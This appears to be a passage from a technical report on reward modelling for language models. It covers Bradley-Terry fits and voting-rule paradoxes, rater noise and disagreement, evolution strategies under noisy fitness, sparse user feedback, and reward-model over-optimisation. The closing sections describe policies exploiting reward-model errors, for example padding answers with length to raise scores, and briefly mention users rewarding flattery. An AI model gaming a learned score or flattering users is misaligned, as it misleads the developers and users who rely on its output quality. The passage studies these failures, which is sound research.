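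A more direct remedy is to ask raters how strongly they feel. Wang and colleagues had raters mark the better answer as slightly better, better or much better, then multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known preferred answers, this raised the reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7. Applied directly to the first example, it would give the 40% group three times the weight and put B ahead. But their pipeline would probably have discarded that pair, because it removed pairs whose three raters differed widely or whose average label rounded to zero. A pair with two raters who slightly prefer A and one who finds B much better would fail both tests. The researchers removed these pairs to avoid training on examples without a confident answer. That makes sense if disagreement is noise, but if raters really do want different things, it removes the evidence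 of that. Raters may also use the labels differently, with one choosing "much better" where another with the same strength of preference would choose "slightly better".

### Answers that should not matter

The next example doesn't depend on strength of preference. A woman asks for comments on her short story. Answer A is blunt, answer B is gentle, and answer C is a wordier copy of B. Three raters rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Most raters put A first, and it beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But all five prefer B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60% and C wins 20%.

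If the developer collects every comparison from all five raters, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The win rates predicted from these scores differ from the actual rates for all three pairs.

| Comparison | Raters who agree | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 60% | 42% |
| A better than C | 60% | 78% |
| B better than C | 100% | 82% |

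Without C, the fit would put A ahead of B by 0.41. Including C reverses their order, even though nobody wants C and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The fit therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a group's choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes in an example where five people choose a favourite colour. Three of them rank blue first, but red has seven wins to blue's six.

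This happens because, at the minimum of the training loss, each answer's predicted wins add up to its observed wins. In the table, A's predicted win rates of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do its two observed win rates of 60%. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on each ballot.

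Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this result for preference learning with hidden context. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from a fixed set of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. They add a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. The resulting scores rank the answers in Borda order, though the scores themselves aren't average win rates.

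For language models, the options are whatever answers the policy writes. If the policy produces three slightly worse copies of the gentle answer (B), B's average win rate rises to 85% while A's stays at 60%. A policy that already writes mostly gentle answers could make gentleness look more popular than it is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options, known as the clone effect, among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

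Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the three who want the blunt answer pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with its unchanged 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives raters this incentive.

A different optimiser would not remove the problem. In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues combine evolution strategies with preferences from a population, and report that simple aggregation again produces the Borda count. For example, if each variant earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average fitness depends only on how often it wins. They propose identity preference optimisation, a loss that targets the maximal lottery.

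Replacing the Borda count with another ranking rule would bring its own problems. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF. The theorem covers rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, one voter's ranking must always decide the result. The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If we knew how much each person valued each answer on a common scale, adding up those values would satisfy both conditions without letting one person decide, so the missing information about the strength of preferences matters here too.

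### Majorities that form a cycle

In the previous example, a score could have matched the majority on every pair, but fitting produced a different one. Sometimes no such score exists. Suppose a user asks a vague question, and the assistant can give a brief answer (A), give a detailed answer (B) or ask what the user means (C). From best to worst, a third of people rank these A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in the 1780s.

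If two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no single score can match all three majorities. Matching the first two requires A to score higher than B and B higher than C, but then A scores higher than C, which contradicts the third. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each two-thirds majority requires a lead of log 2, or 0.69, so the leads around the cycle should total 2.08. However, the differences between any three scores around a cycle always total zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, the same prediction it would make if everyone were indifferent.

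If the three answers get equal scores, GRPO should learn nothing from this prompt. But a trained reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, and GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation. A tiny error in the scores could therefore produce large advantages and push the policy towards one of the answers for no good reason.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a score can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The proof assumes that no pair is tied, but it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula or any other link between scores and preference percentages. The result applies to every possible assignment of scores, so changing the training loss can't get around it.

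The frequency of cycles is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of them produced a cycle. They also proved that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The simplest version of this theorem assumes that each rater ranks the answers completely at random. A more general version allows some answers to be more popular than others, if the differences stay within fixed limits.

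This result is less damaging than it sounds. A thousand answers contain about 166 million possible triples, and a single cycle among them is enough for the result to hold. The cycle may also have no effect on which answer is best. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The fourth answer has the highest average win rate, at 52%, so a Bradley-Terry fit to all pairs would rank it first.

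Dong and colleagues connect cycles to the design of the reward model. A reward model converts an answer into a list of features, then converts the features into a score. If the features don't distinguish the brief answer from the clarifying question, the two get the same score and the cycle goes undetected. Richer features separate the answers but expose a conflict that no score can resolve. The researchers split the avoidable part of the loss into one term for missing distinctions and another for conflicts like this. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the sum of the two terms was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A flexible enough scoring layer could ignore the additional features, so the sum presumably rises with many features because of limits on that layer or its training.

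### Rejecting what everybody prefers

So far the fitted score has at least matched unanimous preferences, such as the preference for B over C. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality, and a reward model that can score each answer separately satisfies it. Real reward models must score answers that no rater has seen, so they rely on features. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) discusses how differences between social choice and RLHF affect what the classical theorems imply.

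Ge and colleagues studied reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They assumed that each rater's ranking also comes from such a sum, with weights that differ between raters. Even under this assumption, they proved that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with others in a broad family of similar convex losses, can score one answer above another when every rater prefers the second. The model can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle and a weighted sum could represent them.

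In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct an example in which the fitted score ranks two answers in the opposite order from every rater. Each answer has two features, which could be thought of as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two raters care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second. Nearly all the pairs trade one feature off against the other, so the raters disagree about them. The weighted sum that best fits those pairs goes down when either feature goes up. In the one remaining pair, the answers are almost identical, but the first is slightly better on both features. All three raters prefer it, but it gets the lower score. The two answers are so similar that misranking them adds almost nothing to the loss.

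A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure remains possible for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and suitable limits on their parameters. For each polynomial degree, they construct a set of answers that produces the failure. These results concern carefully chosen data, so they don't show that large reward models often overrule unanimous raters.

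Changing the data can help. For weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy recovered Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions when the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart, though the majority's ranking can still lose. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes the unanimous and majority preferences as constraints and searches for weights that satisfy them. Any solution respects both kinds of preference, but a solution may not exist.

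### The case for a single score

RLHF has produced useful assistants despite these failures, and Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. Developers usually collect at most one label for each pair of answers, so every comparison has a clear winner. They proved that, under this condition, the fitted score ranks first any answer that beats all the others. If several raters label the same pair, the developer can replace their votes with the majority's choice before training. The fitted score then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. In the short-story example, the blunt answer would win, as most raters wanted.

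The guarantee for single labels applies to the labels the developer collected, which may not match the population's preferences. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the short-story example. The blunt answer wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, the gentle one wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Majority voting avoids this randomness but needs several raters per pair, and it treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split.

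It is also debatable whether the majority's favourite is the right answer in that example. Two of the five raters rank the blunt answer last, whereas nobody ranks the gentle one below second, and the gentle one has the better average rank, 1.6 against 1.8. A developer who wants to avoid upsetting people could reasonably choose it. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of people's values would. This hurts the student who needs the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

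Most of the objections do not apply to one person with consistent preferences. That person's ranking has no cycles, so some score always represents it. Gölz and colleagues note that even the strength of the preferences could be inferred from many repeated comparisons, provided the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. The scores would then match that person's values up to an added constant.

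Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a different defence of the model, which is that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best of several replies to a single prompt, but not for ESSA, which averages scores over many prompts. The blunt and bland candidates described earlier tied with an average of 0.6. Squaring every score keeps the order on each prompt but breaks the tie, giving the blunt candidate an average of 0.45 and the bland one 0.36.

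Some conflicts arise only because the reward model lacks information about who is asking. If both the reward model and the policy had information that distinguished the two groups in the first example, each group would get the answer it prefers. The average value would be 0.76, compared with 0.70 when everyone gets B. A user's own words often provide this information, as when the woman with the short story asks for brutal honesty. Without it, Gölz and colleagues see no way to sort anonymous users into groups if each has supplied only one comparison. Information about the user is also less helpful when an answer affects other people. A user may consistently want instructions for harming somebody, and a score fitted to that user's preferences would rank the refusal last.

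## Noisy labels and feedback that comes rarely or late

The results on Bradley-Terry scores and voting rules mostly assume that a developer can collect as many comparisons as needed. In practice, labels are limited, some are mistaken, and most users of a deployed assistant never rate anything. What an optimiser can achieve then depends on how much information each label provides about which answer or model is better.

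### Random error and stable disagreement

When two raters choose different answers, one of them may have been careless, or they may want different things. Asking the same people again helps to distinguish between these explanations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. This was 73.9% if they had first called that reply "much better" and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better".

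If a person has a fixed preference but picks the wrong reply with probability $e$ each time, their two choices agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 68% therefore implies an error rate of 20%. The same formula gives error rates of 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. These figures are rough because the sample was small, participants could call a pair a tie on the second visit, and some may have changed their minds.

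Agreement between different people mixes random error with stable disagreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Researchers usually correct such figures for chance with a statistic called kappa:

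$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

With chance agreement at 50%, this gives a kappa of 0.428, so the experts' agreement was 43% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. That fits the idea that taste causes some of the disagreement, though reports on the arts may also be harder to judge carefully.

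*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels. If the experts disagree because of random mistakes, that limit is too low. Experts who each make independent mistakes 17% of the time would agree with one another in about 72% of cases, but a model that always recognised the better report would agree with a single expert in 83%. If the experts instead disagree because their preferences consistently differ, there may be no better report for a model to recognise.

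Agreement on general chat data is no higher. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with every rater's individual labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5, and kappa was 0.389. Both figures use a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters chose opposite answers and at least one of them expressed more than a slight preference.

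Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers filtered the labels first. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.489 on the raw labels. Their filtering of divided pairs, described earlier, used only the three most similar labels for each pair and raised kappa to 0.878. But this kind of selection raises agreement even if the labels are random. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement.

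Errors can also systematically favour one position. Raters in the same dataset preferred the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression, or that better models may have written more of the second answers. If reading order is the cause, collecting more labels with the answers in the same order won't remove the error.

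### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs and recorded why raters might have disagreed. They could record several reasons for one pair, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors or invented facts in an answer | 14% | 24% |
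| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Both answers address the request, but people differ in how much they want to read. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One answer described the program and the other imitated its command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and here a clarifying question could settle which one the user meant.

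The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference and little from mistakes. The table supports this, but it describes how the answers differed, and nobody asked the raters to judge the same pairs again. The answers' length could cause raters to disagree about the necklaces even if the same raters would choose differently on another day, so the label could still be noisy.

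Reward models trained on these labels scored divided pairs much like pairs on which raters agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the raters' combined scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 points when most raters saw a tie. An optimiser that uses this reward model will therefore favour one answer almost as strongly when people are divided as when they agree.

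### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose raters would prefer a new model's answers to the old model's 52% of the time, and a developer wants to test whether the new model is better. The standard error of a win rate near 50% over $n$ independent comparisons is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the 2-point lead over 50% equals two standard errors when $n$ is 2,500. Even then, the observed rate will fall below 52% about half the time, so a developer who wants an 80% chance of passing the two-standard-error test needs about 5,000 comparisons.

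Random error makes this much more expensive. If a quarter of the labels come out reversed, the expected win rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.52 + 0.25 \times 0.48 = 0.51$$

The lead has halved, but the standard error for a given number of labels is the same, so the developer needs 10,000 comparisons instead of 2,500. In general, an error rate of $e$ multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2e)^2$. The 20% error rate suggested by the repeated judgements would raise the 2,500 to about 6,900, and the 29% rate for slight preferences would raise it to more than 14,000. Because slight preferences had low consistency, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the 291 pairs labelled "much better" in its main experiments. This makes each label more reliable but leaves the model without examples of close calls.

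As noted earlier, more labels help only with random error, so a stable 52–48 split would remain however many the developer collected.

### Noise in evolution strategies

An evolution strategy (ES) trained on preferences has to make this kind of comparison for every variant in every generation. Suppose a variant's fitness is its win rate over 300 labelled comparisons with a fixed opponent, and the variants' true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Sampling error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so it accounts for most of the difference between the variants' scores.

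Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, derived how noise affects an update. In the version of ES they studied, each perturbation's weight is its variant's z-score, the distance from the population's mean fitness in standard deviations. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true scores and $n$ the standard deviation of the random error. If fitness changes in proportion to the perturbation, the expected movement in the direction that raises fitness fastest is

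$$\alpha\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $s = 1$ and $n = 2.9$, the update moves only 33% as far in that direction as it would without noise. If a quarter of the labels are also reversed, $s$ falls to 0.5 and the figure drops to 17%. Four times as many labels would bring it back to 33%.

Noise barely changes the length of the update. Because z-scores always have the same spread, that length depends almost entirely on the step size, the number of parameters and the number of variants. Noise instead replaces useful movement with movement in a random direction.

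The random movement shrinks with the square root of the number of variants. Dailey and colleagues estimate that, with 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. Training still works because most of those directions barely affect the model's answers. In their Sudoku experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the improvement per update levelled off at about 30 variants. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, as models get larger, runs with fewer variants come closer to the reward reached with 64. Once there are enough variants, extra labels should therefore help more when used for larger batches, which reduce $n$.

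Larger perturbations also make differences between variants easier to detect, up to a point. Partway through training with perturbations of size 0.001, nearly every variant did worse than the model it came from. The model kept improving because the less bad variants still pointed in useful directions, and averaging cancelled much of the rest. Perturbations of 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced more variants that beat the current model, but training made much less progress because noise hid the differences between variants.

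The noise in these experiments came from puzzle scores that jump irregularly as the parameters change, with no human raters involved. The formula should also apply to independent mistakes by raters, but not to a bias they all share.

*EA4LLM* (2025) scores every variant on the same random subset of the data at each step, to reduce the effect of luck on the scores. This isn't possible with live conversations, because a user who has talked to one variant can't have the same conversation afresh with another.

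Z-scores are more sensitive to extreme scores than ranks are. Suppose five variants score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.90, and the last score is a fluke. Their z-scores are −0.60, −0.53, −0.47, −0.40 and 2.00, so the fluke dominates the update and the second-best variant gets a negative weight. The ranking formula in *EA4LLM* gives weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 instead. But this means the variants at 0.50 and 0.53 get weights of −1 and 0.5, even though a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance with 300 labels each.

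Z-scores can also exaggerate small differences when the population is very small. With two variants, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 unless the fitness is equal, so one extra correct answer in the batch moves the model as far as a hundred would. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) found that ES with two variants and right-or-wrong rewards collapsed or got worse with this normalisation. Without it, ES with two variants improved results on the GSM8K and TREC benchmarks across capable models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A small population can therefore fail because of how the optimiser scales the scores, even when the scores contain enough information to learn from.

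### Rewards that rise and then fall

Random movement can eventually undo the gains from training. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems with fixed training settings. They tried ES with populations of 10, 20 and 30, and GRPO with groups of 8, 12 and 30. With both methods, the reward rose quickly, peaked and then declined. They measured it on the training problems, so a failure to generalise can't explain the decline.

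Their explanation is that a few directions in parameter space affect the reward strongly, while many affect it weakly. In their simplified model, the strong directions have a curvature of 1.0 and the weak ones 0.05. If each update corrects 10% of the error in a strong direction and 0.5% of the error in a weak one, the error in the strong directions has fallen by 88% after 20 updates. Random drift in the weak directions builds up more slowly and has reached only 18% of its eventual variance. The reward peaks around when little is left to gain in the strong directions, then falls as the drift continues.

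In the simplified model, larger populations reduce the drift and raise the final reward. The timing of the peak and the depth of the fall also varied with population size in the real ES runs. The GRPO runs were noisier, so they are weaker evidence for the explanation. A decline isn't inevitable, since Dailey and colleagues saw steady improvement over 500 updates with 30 variants and 800 problems.

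In this failure the score itself falls, unlike in over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stops improving. A developer who is watching the score can therefore stop training at the peak. This is easy when a program can mark answers at almost no cost. With human raters, it takes about 2,500 labels to detect that the latest model wins only 48% of comparisons with an earlier one, and each further check needs as many again.

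### Who leaves a rating

Users of a deployed assistant could in principle supply labels for free. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant at Google that shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, containing about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%).

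Such a small share would matter less if it were a random sample. But suppose 80% of replies satisfy the user, and users rate 0.4% of the replies that satisfy them and 1.4% of those that don't. The overall rate is then 0.6%, as in the Google data, but 47% of the ratings are negative although only 20% of replies were unsatisfactory. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

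A constant bias of this kind might still leave two models in the right order. The bias is more harmful if the models affect who responds. If a model makes impatient users give up without leaving a rating, it loses their negative ratings, so its average could go up. Optimising only the average would then favour the behaviour that made those users give up.

Users who do give ratings may also rate a chat higher than they think it deserves. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people straight after a chat and also asked them for a rating. Many gave a perfect 5, but scores generated from their interview answers were more spread out and included a substantial share of 1s and 2s. An automatic method produced the interview scores, so its errors could explain part of the gap. Users can also reward flattery, which is better discussed with the effects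 of optimising a learned score.

### Which reply earned the rating

A yes-or-no rating contains at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If 90% of ratings are positive, each contains only 0.47 bits on average. When a user rates a conversation of twenty replies once, at the end, that fraction of a bit is the only feedback on all twenty. The couple planning their holiday, for instance, might have clicked thumbs-up because the third reply suggested the right island, even though the eleventh gave the wrong ferry times.

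Working out which actions led to a result is called credit assignment. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, notes that feedback on a final outcome makes this harder because it shows little about where things went right or wrong. If an optimiser applies GRPO to the whole conversation, every token in all twenty replies gets the same advantage, including the tokens in the replies about the ferry.

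A developer can tell good replies from bad ones with enough rated conversations, but it takes a lot of them. Suppose a better third reply in a twenty-reply conversation raises the chance of a thumbs-up at the end only from 78% to 82%, because the other nineteen replies also matter. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 800 rated conversations with each version of the reply. If users rate 2% of conversations, the developer needs about 80,000 conversations in total. This estimate also assumes that the third reply plays the same role in every conversation, but real conversations have usually diverged by then.

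### Getting more information from a conversation

A developer can estimate how two candidate replies affect later turns by having a simulated user continue the conversation several times from each and comparing the average final scores. If six of eight continuations succeed after one reply and four of eight after the other, the first looks better by 25 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 23 points, so a reliable comparison takes many more continuations. The comparison also depends on the simulated user reacting as a real one would.

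Another option is to evaluate every turn. *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that helps users complete tasks through conversation. The system improves by evolving a collection of written strategies, while its language models stay fixed. Four agents, each run by a language model, take part in every turn, and each one criticises the previous agent's work before doing its own. A strategy's fitness is mainly its positive feedback minus its negative feedback, divided by the number of times the system has used it. As a direct attempt at credit assignment, a language model also judges whether each strategy helped or did harm after a failed conversation.

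On MultiWOZ 2.0, a standard collection of task conversations, the system had a combined score of 114.86 with Llama3-8B and 120.59 with GPT-5.1, compared with 113.88 for the best earlier system. The earlier results came from the original papers, which may have used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. Each user message came from the dataset regardless of the system's previous reply, so a bad reply could not annoy the user or derail the conversation. The combined score mostly measures whether the system supplied the right information, which a program can check.

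Real users often react to a reply in their next message, without being asked. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, together more than 13 times the number with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier agreed with human labels on 75% of a test sample. It labelled about three quarters of all turns neutral, but only 75% of those labels were right, so it probably missed more emotional reactions than it found. Average tone correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether a developer kept using the assistant.

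What a follow-up message means also depends on why the person is using the system. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), whose full title includes the phrase "noisy as a learning signal", draws on two public collections of chats. Users in LMSYS-chat-1M came to compare models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more odd or badly defined requests than those in WildChat, which reflects everyday use more closely. A user who is testing a model may push back on a good answer to see what happens.

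The content of a complaint can be more useful than its tone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a model's revisions fixed the problem significantly more often when the model had seen the user's feedback. When the model could not fix the problem without the feedback, a strong judge model often failed to recognise which revision had fixed it. If this holds more widely, a developer cannot replace missing feedback by asking another language model what the user would have thought. The results also suggest that reducing a user's message to positive or negative discards its most valuable part, which is a reason for the interest in written critiques.

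### Predicting the user's reaction

Old conversations record only how users reacted to the replies they received. If a developer changes a reply, nobody knows what the user would have said next, so old conversations cannot directly show whether the new reply is better. In *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (July 2026), Zhao and Jiang proposed a system that first learns to predict how users reacted to the replies they actually received, because these predictions can be checked against old conversations.

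The system edits written instructions, called skills, and does not change the language model's parameters. The model uses a skill to predict, from a conversation up to the assistant's reply, whether the user's next message or action will show that the problem was solved. Another model examines the wrong predictions and proposes a small edit to the skill. The system keeps the edit only if predictions improve on conversations held back for testing. One resulting rule is that a user who writes "OK" may only be acknowledging the message. Another is that advice to change a setting should include something specific, such as a value or a time to check again. A developer can use these rules to improve the instructions for writing replies.

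On conversations with a sales assistant, the skill predicted the outcome correctly more than 75% of the time. The only baseline is guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time because half the test cases were solved and half were not. Zhao and Jiang do not report how well the first version of the skill did or how many test cases there were, and they do not release the data. They mention only a training set and a test set, and if they also used the test set to decide which edits to keep, the reported accuracy is somewhat inflated.

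The result may not carry over to ordinary traffic, where solved and unsolved problems are unlikely to be equally common. If 90% of problems were solved and the skill classified 75% of each kind correctly, only a quarter of its predictions of failure would be correct. The researchers also excluded users who stopped replying for unclear reasons, some of whom were probably dissatisfied.

More importantly, they did not test whether replies written under the new rules satisfy users better. They acknowledge this and recommend a final trial with people. A predictor that is right 75% of the time is like a rater whose labels are reversed a quarter of the time, so by the earlier calculation, detecting a given improvement would take four times as many predictions. That calculation assumes random errors, but a predictor's errors probably follow patterns in the replies. If it wrongly predicts that users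 will accept any advice containing a number, assistants trained on its predictions will learn to include numbers.

An older method uses predictions more directly. According to Zhao and Jiang, See and Manning in 2021 predicted whether a user would express dissatisfaction in the next turn and ranked possible replies by that prediction. This scores every reply without waiting for the conversation to end. But a reply that avoids a complaint in the next message can still cause trouble later, as the wrong ferry times would.

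### What evolution strategies can do with a late score

Results on automatically marked puzzles support the claim by Salimans and colleagues that ES copes well with late scores. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, ES raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles from 0.2% to 29.5%. In both cases, answers were scored only once they were complete.

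ES does this by measuring whether a change to the whole model improved conversations on average, without working out which step caused the result. Suppose one variant suggests better islands, which raises its approval rate by 4 points, but gives worse ferry times, which lowers it by 4. Its fitness is unchanged, so the update cannot keep the first change and drop the second. Other variants may combine the two changes differently, so ES can eventually separate them, but it needs more variants and more scores. A rating for each reply would have shown at once that the island suggestions got better and the ferry times got worse.

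In the puzzle experiments, a program could also score every attempt. If 30 variants each need 300 rated conversations and users rate 2% of them, a single update requires 450,000 conversations, and 500 updates require 225 million. Tolerating late scores does not reduce that number. A reward model could score the unrated conversations, but the optimiser would then be optimising a prediction of what users think, and more training could make that prediction less accurate.

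## What happens when a learned score is optimised too hard

A reward model learns from answers that a policy wrote earlier, and it may score similar answers fairly accurately. Optimisation then shifts the policy towards answers with high scores, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. These errors can account for a growing share of the apparent improvement, until true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

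### How selection favours mistakes

Suppose an answer's score equals its true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer draws 16 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. On average, the chosen answer scores 2.5 points above the mean, but its quality is only 1.25 points above the mean. Random error accounts for the other half of the apparent gain. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3.

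*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this effect regressional Goodhart. The share of the gain in score that reflects better quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. With a noisy reward model, answers therefore improve less than their scores suggest, but under these assumptions more optimisation still improves them.

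Quality can fall if the reward model's errors get worse as answers become less like the training data. Length is a common example. Suppose the labelled answers have 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they contain more information. The reward model may learn to reward length itself. As the policy's answers grow towards 300 words, score and quality rise together. A 1,000-word answer scores even higher, although the reader has to search for the useful paragraph. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers in other experiments, even when a short answer would have been better.

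*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that summaries became too long when the reward came from preferences about quality, but too short when it measured factual consistency with the source, presumably because a very short summary contains fewer claims that could contradict the source.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to these methods changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse.

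### The gold-standard experiment

Finding where quality peaks means measuring it at many points during optimisation, which would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each proxy. They could then compare the proxy score with the gold score at every stage.

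They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Where either curve returns to zero, the policy's gold-model score is no better than when it started, although its proxy score is far higher.

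Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted results for up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula that has only been fitted to existing data. They are less confident about the reinforcement learning formula near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

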